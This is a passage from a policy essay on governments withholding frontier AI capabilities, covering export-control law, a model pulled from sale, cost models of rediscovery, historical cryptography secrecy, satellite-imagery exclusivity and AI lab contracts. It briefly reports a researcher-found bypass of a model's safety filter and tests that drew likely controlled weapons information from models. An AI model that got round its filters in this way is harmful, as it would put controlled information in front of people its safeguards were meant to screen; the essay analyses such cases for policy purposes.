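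The legal authority also depends on what the department was trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and the use of the running model.

Weights fit export law best, because a foreign state that obtained them could run the model without any filter. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the control list in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, and the former official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the administration was not enforcing those controls. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect the lab's foreign employees, through the deemed export rule. Rozenshtein notes that permanent residents would be exempt.

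Export rules may well cover some of a model's answers, though the fit is less obvious. The rules define controlled technology by its content, so a missile design is controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about weapons, without using jailbreaks. For at least one category of weapons, every model gave information that would probably be controlled under US arms rules. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

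Just Security argues that when a model gives a user export-controlled information, the lab is probably the exporter, because it chose to give the user access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a lab could be liable even if a user had tricked its model. On this reading, a filter that stops 99% of controlled answers still leaves the lab liable for the rest. Exemptions for published information would cover many answers, but perhaps not those in which the model combined public facts into something new.

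Remote use is the weakest basis for the June order. A foreign accountant who asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet gets neither the weights nor any military information. BIS has not treated cloud computing services as exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The House voted 369 to 22 on January 12 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

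Commerce could reply that it had to block all foreign use because it could not rely on the filters to stop the dangerous answers. The legality of the order would then depend partly on how well Fable 5's classifiers worked, which Sacks and Anthropic disagree about.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending on June 25, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it. BIS has since addressed part of the problem on its own, announcing an interim rule on November 15 on remote access to advanced chips and servers, including through data centers in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The announcement concerns renting computing power, not using a finished model. Even if the bill passed, BIS would probably have to make the model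 itself a controlled item before restricting remote access to it.

### Where the product ends

The filtered version worked fairly well as a commercial product. The filter rerouted some of Fable 5's work, but Anthropic could still charge twice as much for the model as for Opus 4.8, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) noted. When the company relaunched the model, it knew of no universal jailbreak.

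The separation failed because Anthropic and government officials disagreed about what belonged in the product. Anthropic saw finding simple flaws as everyday defensive work that its filter had blocked only out of caution. Officials saw a bypass of that filter as access to the weapon that was meant to be withheld. A better classifier can't resolve this, because somebody first has to decide what it should block. In June the government prevailed on one technique, and ordinary programmers had more of their requests refused.

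Amazon's researchers were also an easier test of the filter than a foreign intelligence service would be, because their findings reached Anthropic, which could then close the gap. An intelligence service would keep a working method secret and spread its attempts over many accounts. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off after only three days on sale, too soon to learn much about such an opponent. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that there is "never a permanent, foolproof fix". If he is right, a filter can make an ability slower and more expensive to reach, but a state that needs absolute secrecy cannot rely on one.

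Nobody has publicly shown how much of Mythos 5's hacking skill a rival could rebuild by distilling Fable 5's permitted answers, though fear of distillation may have contributed to the order. Sorting customers by nationality is also untested at this scale, because Anthropic chose to shut down instead.

Hacking may be one of the easier abilities to withhold, since a request for an exploit is often easy to recognize. But a model that can break a cipher might do so while answering what appears to be an ordinary algebra question. To withhold that ability with a filter, a lab might have to refuse much of the mathematics its customers pay for.

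## How long does a withheld capability stay exclusive, and what does the silence cost?

If a model learns to break a cipher, the state that withholds the method benefits only while nobody else has it. The harm can last longer. The lab loses sales, other researchers can't build on the result, and people who rely on the cipher may not know to replace it.

### A simple calculation

Let h be the chance that someone else finds the capability in any given month, and assume that it never changes. The capability then stays exclusive for 1/h months on average, just as a player needs six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Let b be what exclusive use is worth to the state each month, S the sales the lab loses, and F the value of the work that others would have built on the capability. Withholding is worth it when

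b × 1/h > S + F

Suppose officials value sole use of Fenwick's flaw-finding model at $100 million a month, and withholding it costs Fenwick $1 billion in sales and everyone else $500 million in lost research and repairs.

| | Slow rediscovery | Fast rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of rediscovery (h) | 2% | 20% |
| Average exclusive period | 50 months | 5 months |
| Chance that it is still exclusive after a year | 78% | 7% |
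| Benefit to the state | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Lost sales and follow-on work | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Result | $3.5 billion gain | $1 billion loss |

The state breaks even if the secret lasts 15 months, which corresponds to a monthly chance of about 6.7%.

How long a withheld capability stays exclusive depends heavily on how many teams are looking for it. If one rival team has a 2% chance of rediscovering it each month, ten such teams working independently have about an 18% monthly chance that at least one succeeds (1 – 0.98^10), and the average exclusive period falls from 50 months to between five and six. The chance also rises as rivals' models improve, and it may jump if they learn what to look for from a leak or an official warning. Theft ends exclusivity just as rediscovery does.

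The formula probably makes withholding look better than it is. In the formula, rediscovery only ends the benefit, but a hostile state that finds the browser flaw can also use it against American hospitals that nobody has warned. The formula also assumes that officials would notice the rediscovery, but a foreign intelligence service would not announce it, so officials might keep Fenwick's model off the market to protect a secret that the service already knew.

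### Public-key cryptography

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a secret of this kind in the 1970s. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and supplying those keys was difficult for the armed forces. James Ellis, who worked in communications security at GCHQ, found a hint of another way in a wartime Bell Telephone report. In the report's scheme, the person receiving a call would add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The noise would hide the call from an eavesdropper, even though the callers had never shared a key.

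In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls realizing in bed one night that written messages could be sent securely if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he wrote a secret paper proving that this was possible in theory. He left the practical methods to colleagues because his number theory was weak.

Clifford Cocks found a public-key encryption method in November 1973. The recipient chooses two prime numbers and sends out only their product. With the primes 3 and 5, the product is 15. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The recipient cubes 8 to get 512, divides by 5 and recovers the remainder 2. Only someone who knows the two primes can work out that cubing is the right step. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and 5, but this becomes very hard when the primes have hundreds of digits.

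American academics reached the same ideas without knowing of the British work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case.

| Idea | Secret British paper | Open publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 77 months |
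| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 40 months |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last interval is misleadingly short, because Williamson had the idea long before writing it down. The other two average about 59 months, which would put the monthly chance of rediscovery near 1.7%, close to the slow case. But two intervals are a tiny sample, and they aren't independent. Once Diffie and Hellman had published the general idea, other researchers knew that a practical method was worth looking for, which presumably led to RSA sooner.

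GCHQ did not officially disclose its work on public-key cryptography until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported at the time that Diffie accepted the British had invented it in parallel. By 1997, companies had built much of the internet's security on the academic version, with no contribution from the British work.

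For its last 21 years, the secrecy could not keep the idea from anyone, though it may still have concealed how the British government used it. Ellis explains that professional cryptographers normally reveal their work only when further secrecy has no possible benefit, and his own account omits all specific applications. By that rule, even a tiny remaining benefit justifies silence, because the rule ignores what others could have done with the work.

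### The secrecy orders of 1978

The US government had less control over cryptography, because the researchers worked for universities and small companies. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. The society held the symposium anyway, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency was behind the letter.

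*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two patent applications, one of them for an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university applied for the patent in October 1977, and six months later the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the invention to anyone but federal agents. The order included no reason, end date or explanation of how to appeal.

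The other order covered an inexpensive voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai's group in Seattle planned to sell. Two of the NSA's own directorates opposed the order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, thought so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door", according to a declassified agency history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). An Army reviewer had also advised against secrecy, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. In effect, Inman's experts had told him that the exclusive period was already over, but he chose to "err on the side of national security" (Schneier, *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, 2021).

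The government withdrew both orders within months. Davida's ended in June 1978 after the university's administration intervened. Howard W. Bremer explained in a 1978 letter to Reagan Scurlock that the applicants had not used the formal procedure for challenging an order. Nicolai's group took its story to the journal *Science*, which published it in September, and the government lifted the order in October. Even this short delay was commercially risky. By one calculation, in a discussion of the case on Schneier's site, the inventors would have lost all their foreign patent rights if permission to file abroad had come after October 20.

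These outcomes are weak evidence that mistaken orders get corrected, because one applicant had a university's support and the other had press coverage. As of 1980, no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

Public funding also gave the state some influence over publication, though a strong institution could negotiate how much. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two ask the NSA for support instead. The foundation funded Adleman itself, on the condition that he let it review any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the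 condition and negotiated different wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, but at the same time as it sent them to other specialists.

A nine-member group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a general solution. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that a voluntary system might be the first step toward a compulsory one.

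By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, found security problems in two, and resolved both with the authors. The system burdened researchers little but withheld almost nothing. It suited a field with a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and even there the NSA worried about missing a single "blockbuster" paper. A lab running thousands of copies of a model could produce more results in a week than that field produced in a year, possibly including a blockbuster.

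### The encryption findings of 2026

Something similar happened on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in encryption methods the internet relies on (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics, so users can't simply patch them and have to switch to different encryption. The companies recommended the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers and are not affected by these findings.

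The secret had held for months. According to VandeHei, the labs and the administration had been discussing the subject since the summer. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Anthropic had been on hold since October and Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November, according to anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI paused too.

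Two labs reached such findings within months of each other, which suggests that a capability of this kind does not stay exclusive for long among developers with similar models. This is weaker evidence about a foreign lab with less capable models. The statement also does not specify whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, and they are deliberately withholding their methods and the exact dates. The interval between the discoveries would be some of the best available evidence of how quickly such a capability is rediscovered, but the dates might also help a rival judge how close it was.

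Anthropic had published earlier results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without giving anyone a usable attack. On November 30 the company published another result, on the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. That attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. The findings that the labs withheld affect encryption in use today, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

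### A warning without details

On December 2 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption but did not identify the systems.

Officials had little choice but to reveal part of the secret, because nobody undertakes an expensive replacement of working encryption without a reason. But the warning alerted foreign code-breakers that there was something to find, and it left the public guessing. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes speculation that standard encryption was completely broken and that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Anthropic's separate lattice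 result, published two days before the warning, added to the confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply while shares in security companies rose. The companies and the administration issued coordinated statements three days later to calm the public.

The secret has a natural end date, because the weaknesses will matter much less once people have replaced the affected encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, about seven months after the NSA's warning, instead of several years from now. If the chance of rediscovery is 2% a month, the secret has an 87% chance of lasting those seven months. If it is 20% a month, the secret has a 21% chance. Many hospitals and small companies will take longer to switch, and new encryption does not protect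 messages that a spy agency has already recorded.

Withholding the method for seven months therefore seems reasonable, even if it may not work, but stopping the research is harder to defend. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, draws this distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts delays in disclosure while people assess a finding and protect their systems. But she argues that slowing research does not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that people can trust encryption only if specialists keep trying to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

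The best argument for a pause is that spies cannot steal a method nobody has developed. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. The argument is persuasive if the labs are easy to break into and foreign researchers are far from finding the method themselves. If foreign researchers are close, a pause only lets them catch up.

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months of work to the pause, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. The comparison is rough, because the lead in breaking ciphers may be longer or shorter than the lead in general ability, and a paused team can resume with better models.

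The NSA is considering stricter rules that, according to Geo News, could require security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work, give the agency a first look at important findings and limit what commercial users can do. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Some foreign cryptographers fear that officials could classify their work and then bar them from reading it. The security specialist Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead, and told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Sam Altman sided with the government, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and saying officials should decide who sees what and when.

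The NSA says its work with the labs protects them from foreign spies who are "actively targeting" their technology and staff, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This is consistent with the reports of a pause, because an agency that protects a lab's research may also ask the lab to do less research.

OpenAI and Anthropic are already adding safeguards to their commercial models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Customers who test encryption professionally may find the models less useful, and a lab that has stopped its own research will find it harder to judge which questions are dangerous.

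### How far behind the followers are

When an ability comes with general skill, as Fenwick's did, rivals with weaker models have almost no chance of rediscovering it at first, and then several of them get it at about the same time. A model that assumes a constant monthly chance of rediscovery therefore fits poorly. The exclusive period is roughly the time the next models take to catch up with the leading one.

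Estimates of that gap in 2026 run from about three months to a year. The shortest, 90 days, is a secondhand figure from Reuters' source about Chinese models in general. In June, Anthropic forecast that models comparable to Mythos would arrive in 6 to 12 months. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. These are forecasts and impressions, not measurements of when an open-weight model matched a closed one at a particular skill.

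If Fenwick's model stayed exclusive for 3 to 12 months, the state would gain $300 million to $1.2 billion by withholding it, or $100 million a month. Even the top of that range is below the assumed cost of $1.5 billion. If officials valued exclusive use at $500 million a month instead, they would break even at three months. When the gap is short, withholding therefore makes sense only for capabilities that are worth a great deal each month or that defenders can make harmless before the gap closes.

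The consequences of another lab catching up also depend on whether it publishes its model's weights. If a Chinese lab keeps its model to itself, the United States loses its lead over China, but criminals gain nothing. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally strong model, criminals have it too, so the American lab has little left to withhold.

### Inventions that others could not build on

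The lost follow-on work, F in the calculation, is the hardest loss to observe because the inventions were never made. Patent secrecy orders offer some evidence. They can cover inventions that a private company funded entirely by itself. Some forbid only export, while others forbid all disclosure. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

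Researchers have used these orders to study the effects of secrecy. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Daniel Gross, 2019) examines the patent secrecy program of the Second World War. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues, 2023) uses the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to study whether patents spread knowledge.

If a lab waits to publish a training method until the danger has passed, the method may be obsolete by then, and the researchers who would have improved it may be working on something else. AI labs read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so ideas may leak despite a secrecy order. Leaks would reduce both the harm to research and the benefit to the state.

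The House committee's 1980 report describes a secrecy order that stayed in force after the invention it covered was declassified. In November 1963 the government put the order on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 military aircraft. By June 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap tiles waiting for destruction. The Air Force faced a bill of about $650,000 to dispose of all its waste tiles, and it declassified the material that September. Conductron had told the Air Force that the tiles would be ideal for commercial products such as antennas. Yet the secrecy order on the patent application remained until February 1975, more than four years after the tiles were declassified, and the patent was issued a year later.

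A delay like this can happen without anyone intending it. The Patent Office cannot lift a secrecy order until the agency that requested it agrees, and a state of emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 let existing orders continue without review until 1979. An AI model held back for four years by such an oversight would have no commercial value left.

A product can sometimes be sold without revealing the secret behind it. According to the same report, a Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's special ship paint and defy them to copy it within any reasonable time, but that they could learn everything from a patent application. A lab can likewise sell access to a model without publishing its training methods. But a rival can learn much more from a model's answers than from a barrel of paint, and a customer who asks the model for a cipher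 attack receives the secret itself.

### The halt to public capability reports

Secrecy also reduces public reporting on what models can do. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing The Wall Street Journal). The body is presumably the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

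Officials have reason to worry about such reports, because a detailed test result can show a rival which abilities are achievable. But launches, benchmark scores and customers' own experience already reveal much of this. The reports would reveal the most new information about dangerous skills that labs don't advertise, and officials could remove those parts and publish the rest.

A hospital choosing between two models loses a comparison by a government tester that sells neither. It can still use tests by private firms, but those firms may not get access to a model before launch or have the secret information needed to test it against real threats. Researchers lose results they could use to check their own methods. A lab with an excellent model may also be worse off, because customers have more reason to believe a government tester than the lab's own advertising.

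The loss was more noticeable because Hsiao's report appeared on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. A public evaluation might have helped outsiders judge whether the bypass Amazon found was a minor fault or a serious danger. Instead, they had to choose between Anthropic's tests and officials' descriptions of evidence the public could not read.

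Regular public tests of American and foreign models would also show how quickly the gap between them is closing. Without such tests, Congress and investors have little basis to challenge an official who claims that a withheld capability will stay exclusive for years.

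## Do exclusivity clauses hold?

A state that wants exclusive use for only a few months could buy it instead of imposing secrecy. The lab would agree to the limit, get paid for it and know when it would end. But the two sides would have to specify in the contract what the lab was selling, often before the model existed.

### What the state can buy

| Term | What the contract must define | Why that is hard for a future model |
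|---|---|---|
| Sole use of a model | Which versions count as the model | Labs keep retraining their models and distill smaller ones from them |
| Sole use of one ability | A test that shows whether a model has it | The ability may come with general skill and surprise both sides |
| A head start of fixed length | The event that starts the clock, and the treatment of updates | The lab may finish a new version before the period ends |
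| Reserved computing capacity | An amount of computing power and a guaranteed speed | Nobody knows how much the next model will need for each task |
| A veto over other customers | The grounds, a deadline and who counts as a customer | The risk a customer poses depends on what the model can do |

Suppose an agency offers to buy exclusive rights to Fenwick's new model before anyone has tested it. If the contract covers only the current version, Fenwick can train the model for a few more weeks and sell the result as a different one. If it covers everything Fenwick later builds from the model, it may include most of the company's future products. The contract also has to settle whether Fenwick's own programmers may use the model, because they will be slower to build the next one without it.

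Sole use of one ability looks narrower, but a clause written in January couldn't name the ability to find flaws in browsers, because nobody knows yet that the model has it. The agency could instead ask for sole use of any ability that matters to national security, but it would then decide after the tests what it had bought, and Fenwick could hardly price that.

Reserved capacity is the easiest term to write down, because both sides can count chips and hours. The agency gets reliable service but no secrecy, because the lab can still sell to others. But if the next model needs ten times the computing power per task, the agency gets a tenth of the work it planned for. It may then try to restrict other customers' access, as officials did when they feared that a wider release of Mythos would slow the government's use.

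A veto can be mild or severe depending on its wording. By Sam Altman's account, officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one, with no contract to limit their grounds for refusal or set a deadline. A written veto could give officials five working days to object on listed grounds, and the sale would go ahead unless they objected.

None of these terms binds a rival, so if the monthly chance of rediscovery is 20%, a twelve-month clause provides fewer than five months of real exclusivity on average.

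### The Ikonos purchase

The United States tried a purchase of this kind in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan. Space Imaging, a struggling Colorado company, was then the only American seller of satellite pictures sharp enough to show objects a meter across. The Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) bought exclusive rights to every picture the company's Ikonos satellite took of the war zone, for $1,912,500 a month, according to Aviation Week's *Shutter Control*. UPI (2001) reported that NIMA also paid $20 per square kilometer for at least 10,000 square kilometers, which adds at least $200,000. *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, published by AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, quotes the company's central promise that it "will not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the pictures to anyone else.

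The government could have tried to stop the sales without paying. A 1992 law requires operators of private imaging satellites to have a federal license, and a 1994 presidential directive lets the commerce secretary restrict what they photograph and sell when national security is at stake. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026).

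One reason to avoid shutter control was the risk of losing in court. According to Simpson's *Coverage of Terrorism*, an association of broadcast news directors had promised to sue the first time the government used the power. It would have argued that shutter control was prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which the Supreme Court almost never allows. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the power is fairly safe from such a challenge because the order goes to a satellite company and not to a newspaper. No court has had to decide the question. Another reason, given in Rowberg's report for Congress, *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite* (2002), was that an order could have done the company severe financial harm, whereas a purchase preserved its income.

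Critics called the deal disguised censorship. Simpson compares it to the "preclusive buying" of the Second World War, when the United States bought up tungsten to keep it from Nazi Germany. The British journalist Duncan Campbell reported that officials backdated the purchase. According to Campbell, they decided on it on October 10, soon after news organizations had tried to buy pictures of a settlement where bombs had reportedly killed many civilians. Space Imaging's chief executive, John Copple, told AFCEA that the company had opened the talks itself, after discussing a volume discount with NIMA since August. Both accounts could be true, because the same contract would have given the company a large order and the agency the secrecy it wanted.

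The deal was easy to price because Space Imaging already sold its pictures to the press. It had charged newspapers $500 a picture, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and FlightGlobal put the top price at $3,000. To match the monthly fee through press sales, the company would have had to sell about 3,800 pictures at the lower price or 640 at the higher one. Both sides also knew what they were trading, because Ikonos's pictures would be as sharp in November as in October. NIMA could also easily notice a breach, since any new one-meter picture of Kandahar in a newspaper would almost certainly have come from Space Imaging.

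The contract took effect on October 7 and ran for 30 days, but it also covered pictures taken since September 11. NIMA renewed it once, on November 5, with the right to leave at any time, and kept the pictures from the public until at least January 5, 2002. The exclusive purchase then apparently lapsed, most likely because the Taliban were losing Kandahar, their last major city, and because NIMA would soon have had to pay a second company. That company, DigitalGlobe, had launched a sharper satellite on October 18 and expected it to be ready by mid-January.

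NIMA later paid for imaging capacity rather than exclusive rights. Its next large contract with Space Imaging was worth at least $120 million over three years, with a ceiling of $500 million over five, according to SpaceNews. In 2003 it also put several million dollars into satellites that DigitalGlobe had not yet built, and specified a resolution of half a meter, according to Space Daily. Engineers can promise a resolution years ahead because it depends mainly on the optics, whereas an AI lab cannot promise that its next model will find flaws in browsers but not in power stations.

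A contract for capacity can also leave the supplier dependent on the state. In 2012 NIMA's successor told GeoEye, which had absorbed Space Imaging, that it would not renew a contract worth $3.5 billion. The program had supplied about 41% of GeoEye's revenue the year before, according to Satellite Today's *GeoEye Mulls Survival Options After Losing NGA EnhancedView Contract* (2012).

### When other countries sell similar pictures

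Even in 2001, NIMA did not control all satellite imagery of Afghanistan. France helped by stopping its own company, Spot Image, from selling pictures of the country, but an Israeli-American partnership sold two-week-old pictures with a resolution of about three meters. Rowberg predicted that shutter control and exclusive purchases would both become less effective as foreign satellites multiplied.

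US rules on satellite imagery came to reflect foreign competition. For years American companies could not sell pictures of Israel sharper than two meters. The government relaxed the limit to 0.4 meters after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold better ones, according to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack. In 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote its licensing rules to keep the United States the "flag of choice" for satellite operators, it explained in the Federal Register (2020). The new rules limit restrictions to the smallest area and shortest period necessary, and take account of what foreign companies sell.

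To apply such a rule, officials must be able to tell whether two products are equivalent. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile treats data as "substantially the same" if one product is a market substitute for the other, and lists what to compare, such as resolution and how often the satellite returns to the same place. An exclusivity clause for a frontier model would need a similar list, because two models with the same score on a programming test may differ greatly in how well they find flaws in old hospital software.

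The war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, tested the prediction. On March 6, Planet Labs, a California company that photographs most of the world's land every day, began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf by four days, and later by fourteen. On April 4 it began withholding them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that the US government had asked for this, and that Planet understood the request to cover all providers. Its competitor Vantor also limited access, but said that the government had not contacted it and that it was following its own policy.

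The restrictions did not hide the damage to American bases. *The Washington Post* counted at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. Its reporters started with 128 pictures published by Iranian media and checked 109 of them against free pictures from a European satellite (Kelevitch, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, 2026). Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped covering (Militarnyi, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026).

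The European satellite, one of the substitutes, takes much less sharp pictures, and investigators told Columbia Journalism Review that they had given up stories for lack of Planet's daily coverage. Washington could also extend the restriction through its allies. Kelevitch reports that European export controls delayed pictures of the Gulf of Oman after an American diplomatic request. But the restriction affected Iran, the adversary, least because it had its own sources of satellite pictures. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, argued that a two-week delay already kept Iran from using new pictures to choose targets, and doubted that an indefinite delay added much. His argument supports a short head start over an open-ended one.

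Planet also got worse terms than Space Imaging had. The government asked it to withhold pictures, with no announced payment and no end date. Militarnyi notes that such requests carry weight because the government is the satellite companies' largest customer. Planet began restoring access in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but had restored only part of it by November. Gulf states were looking for suppliers whose service Washington cannot cut off. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites, but it built them with a Finnish company, so it still depends partly on a foreign government.

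### Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI

AI models change faster than satellite pictures, and Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI shows what happens to exclusivity when the product keeps changing. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. It later gained an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI could sell much of its output only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

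Microsoft's license would have ended once OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI's Microsoft License Goes Non-Exclusive*. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves much room for dispute. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had privately agreed to define AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profit, but it depends on prices and marketing as well as on what the system can do.

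OpenAI and Microsoft first tried to fix the clause in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's license to 2032 and made it cover models built after AGI, so the panel's decision would matter less. The same agreement made an exception to Microsoft's exclusivity by letting OpenAI serve US national security customers through any cloud company.

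OpenAI then made a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. The deal was worth up to $50 billion and conflicted with Microsoft's exclusive rights, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but they replaced their agreement on April 27. Willison (2026), a software developer who compared their statements from the two dates, concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

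| | Before April 27, 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Sales through other clouds | Limited | Allowed for all products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Dependent on AGI | Through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Microsoft kept some advantages. It still owns 27% of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*.

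Exclusivity in some form had lasted almost seven years, far longer than a state would need to fix a browser, and the companies ended it by agreement. They dropped the term that depended on what a future model could do. Either company can check the terms that remain, such as a date, a percentage or the order in which products launch.

A state would find such a settlement harder to accept. Microsoft could trade its exclusive license for other commercial benefits, and as a shareholder it gains when OpenAI sells through Amazon. An intelligence agency that had bought sole use of a code-breaking model would get little from a refund once a rival could buy the same model.

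### What current government partnerships offer

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy runs it and is to work with private partners. The executive order leaves most commercial terms for later, so a lab cannot tell from the order alone what it would be free to sell or publish. The order directs the department to draft standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing, and to set policies on the ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization of what the partners develop, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

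Carlton Fields' *Launching the Genesis Mission*, another law firm's analysis, expects partners to face limits on ownership and expensive security obligations. It advises companies to decide beforehand which terms they will not accept. Companies will probably have some room to bargain, because the order cannot by itself supply new money or legal authority, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

The order also allows for cooperative research and development agreements. Under federal law, a company in such an agreement can normally keep the inventions its own employees make, while the government gets a free, non-exclusive license to use them. The parties can keep the research results confidential for up to five years. This protects a company that wants to sell a new battery material, but a frontier model usually stays competitive for much less than five years.

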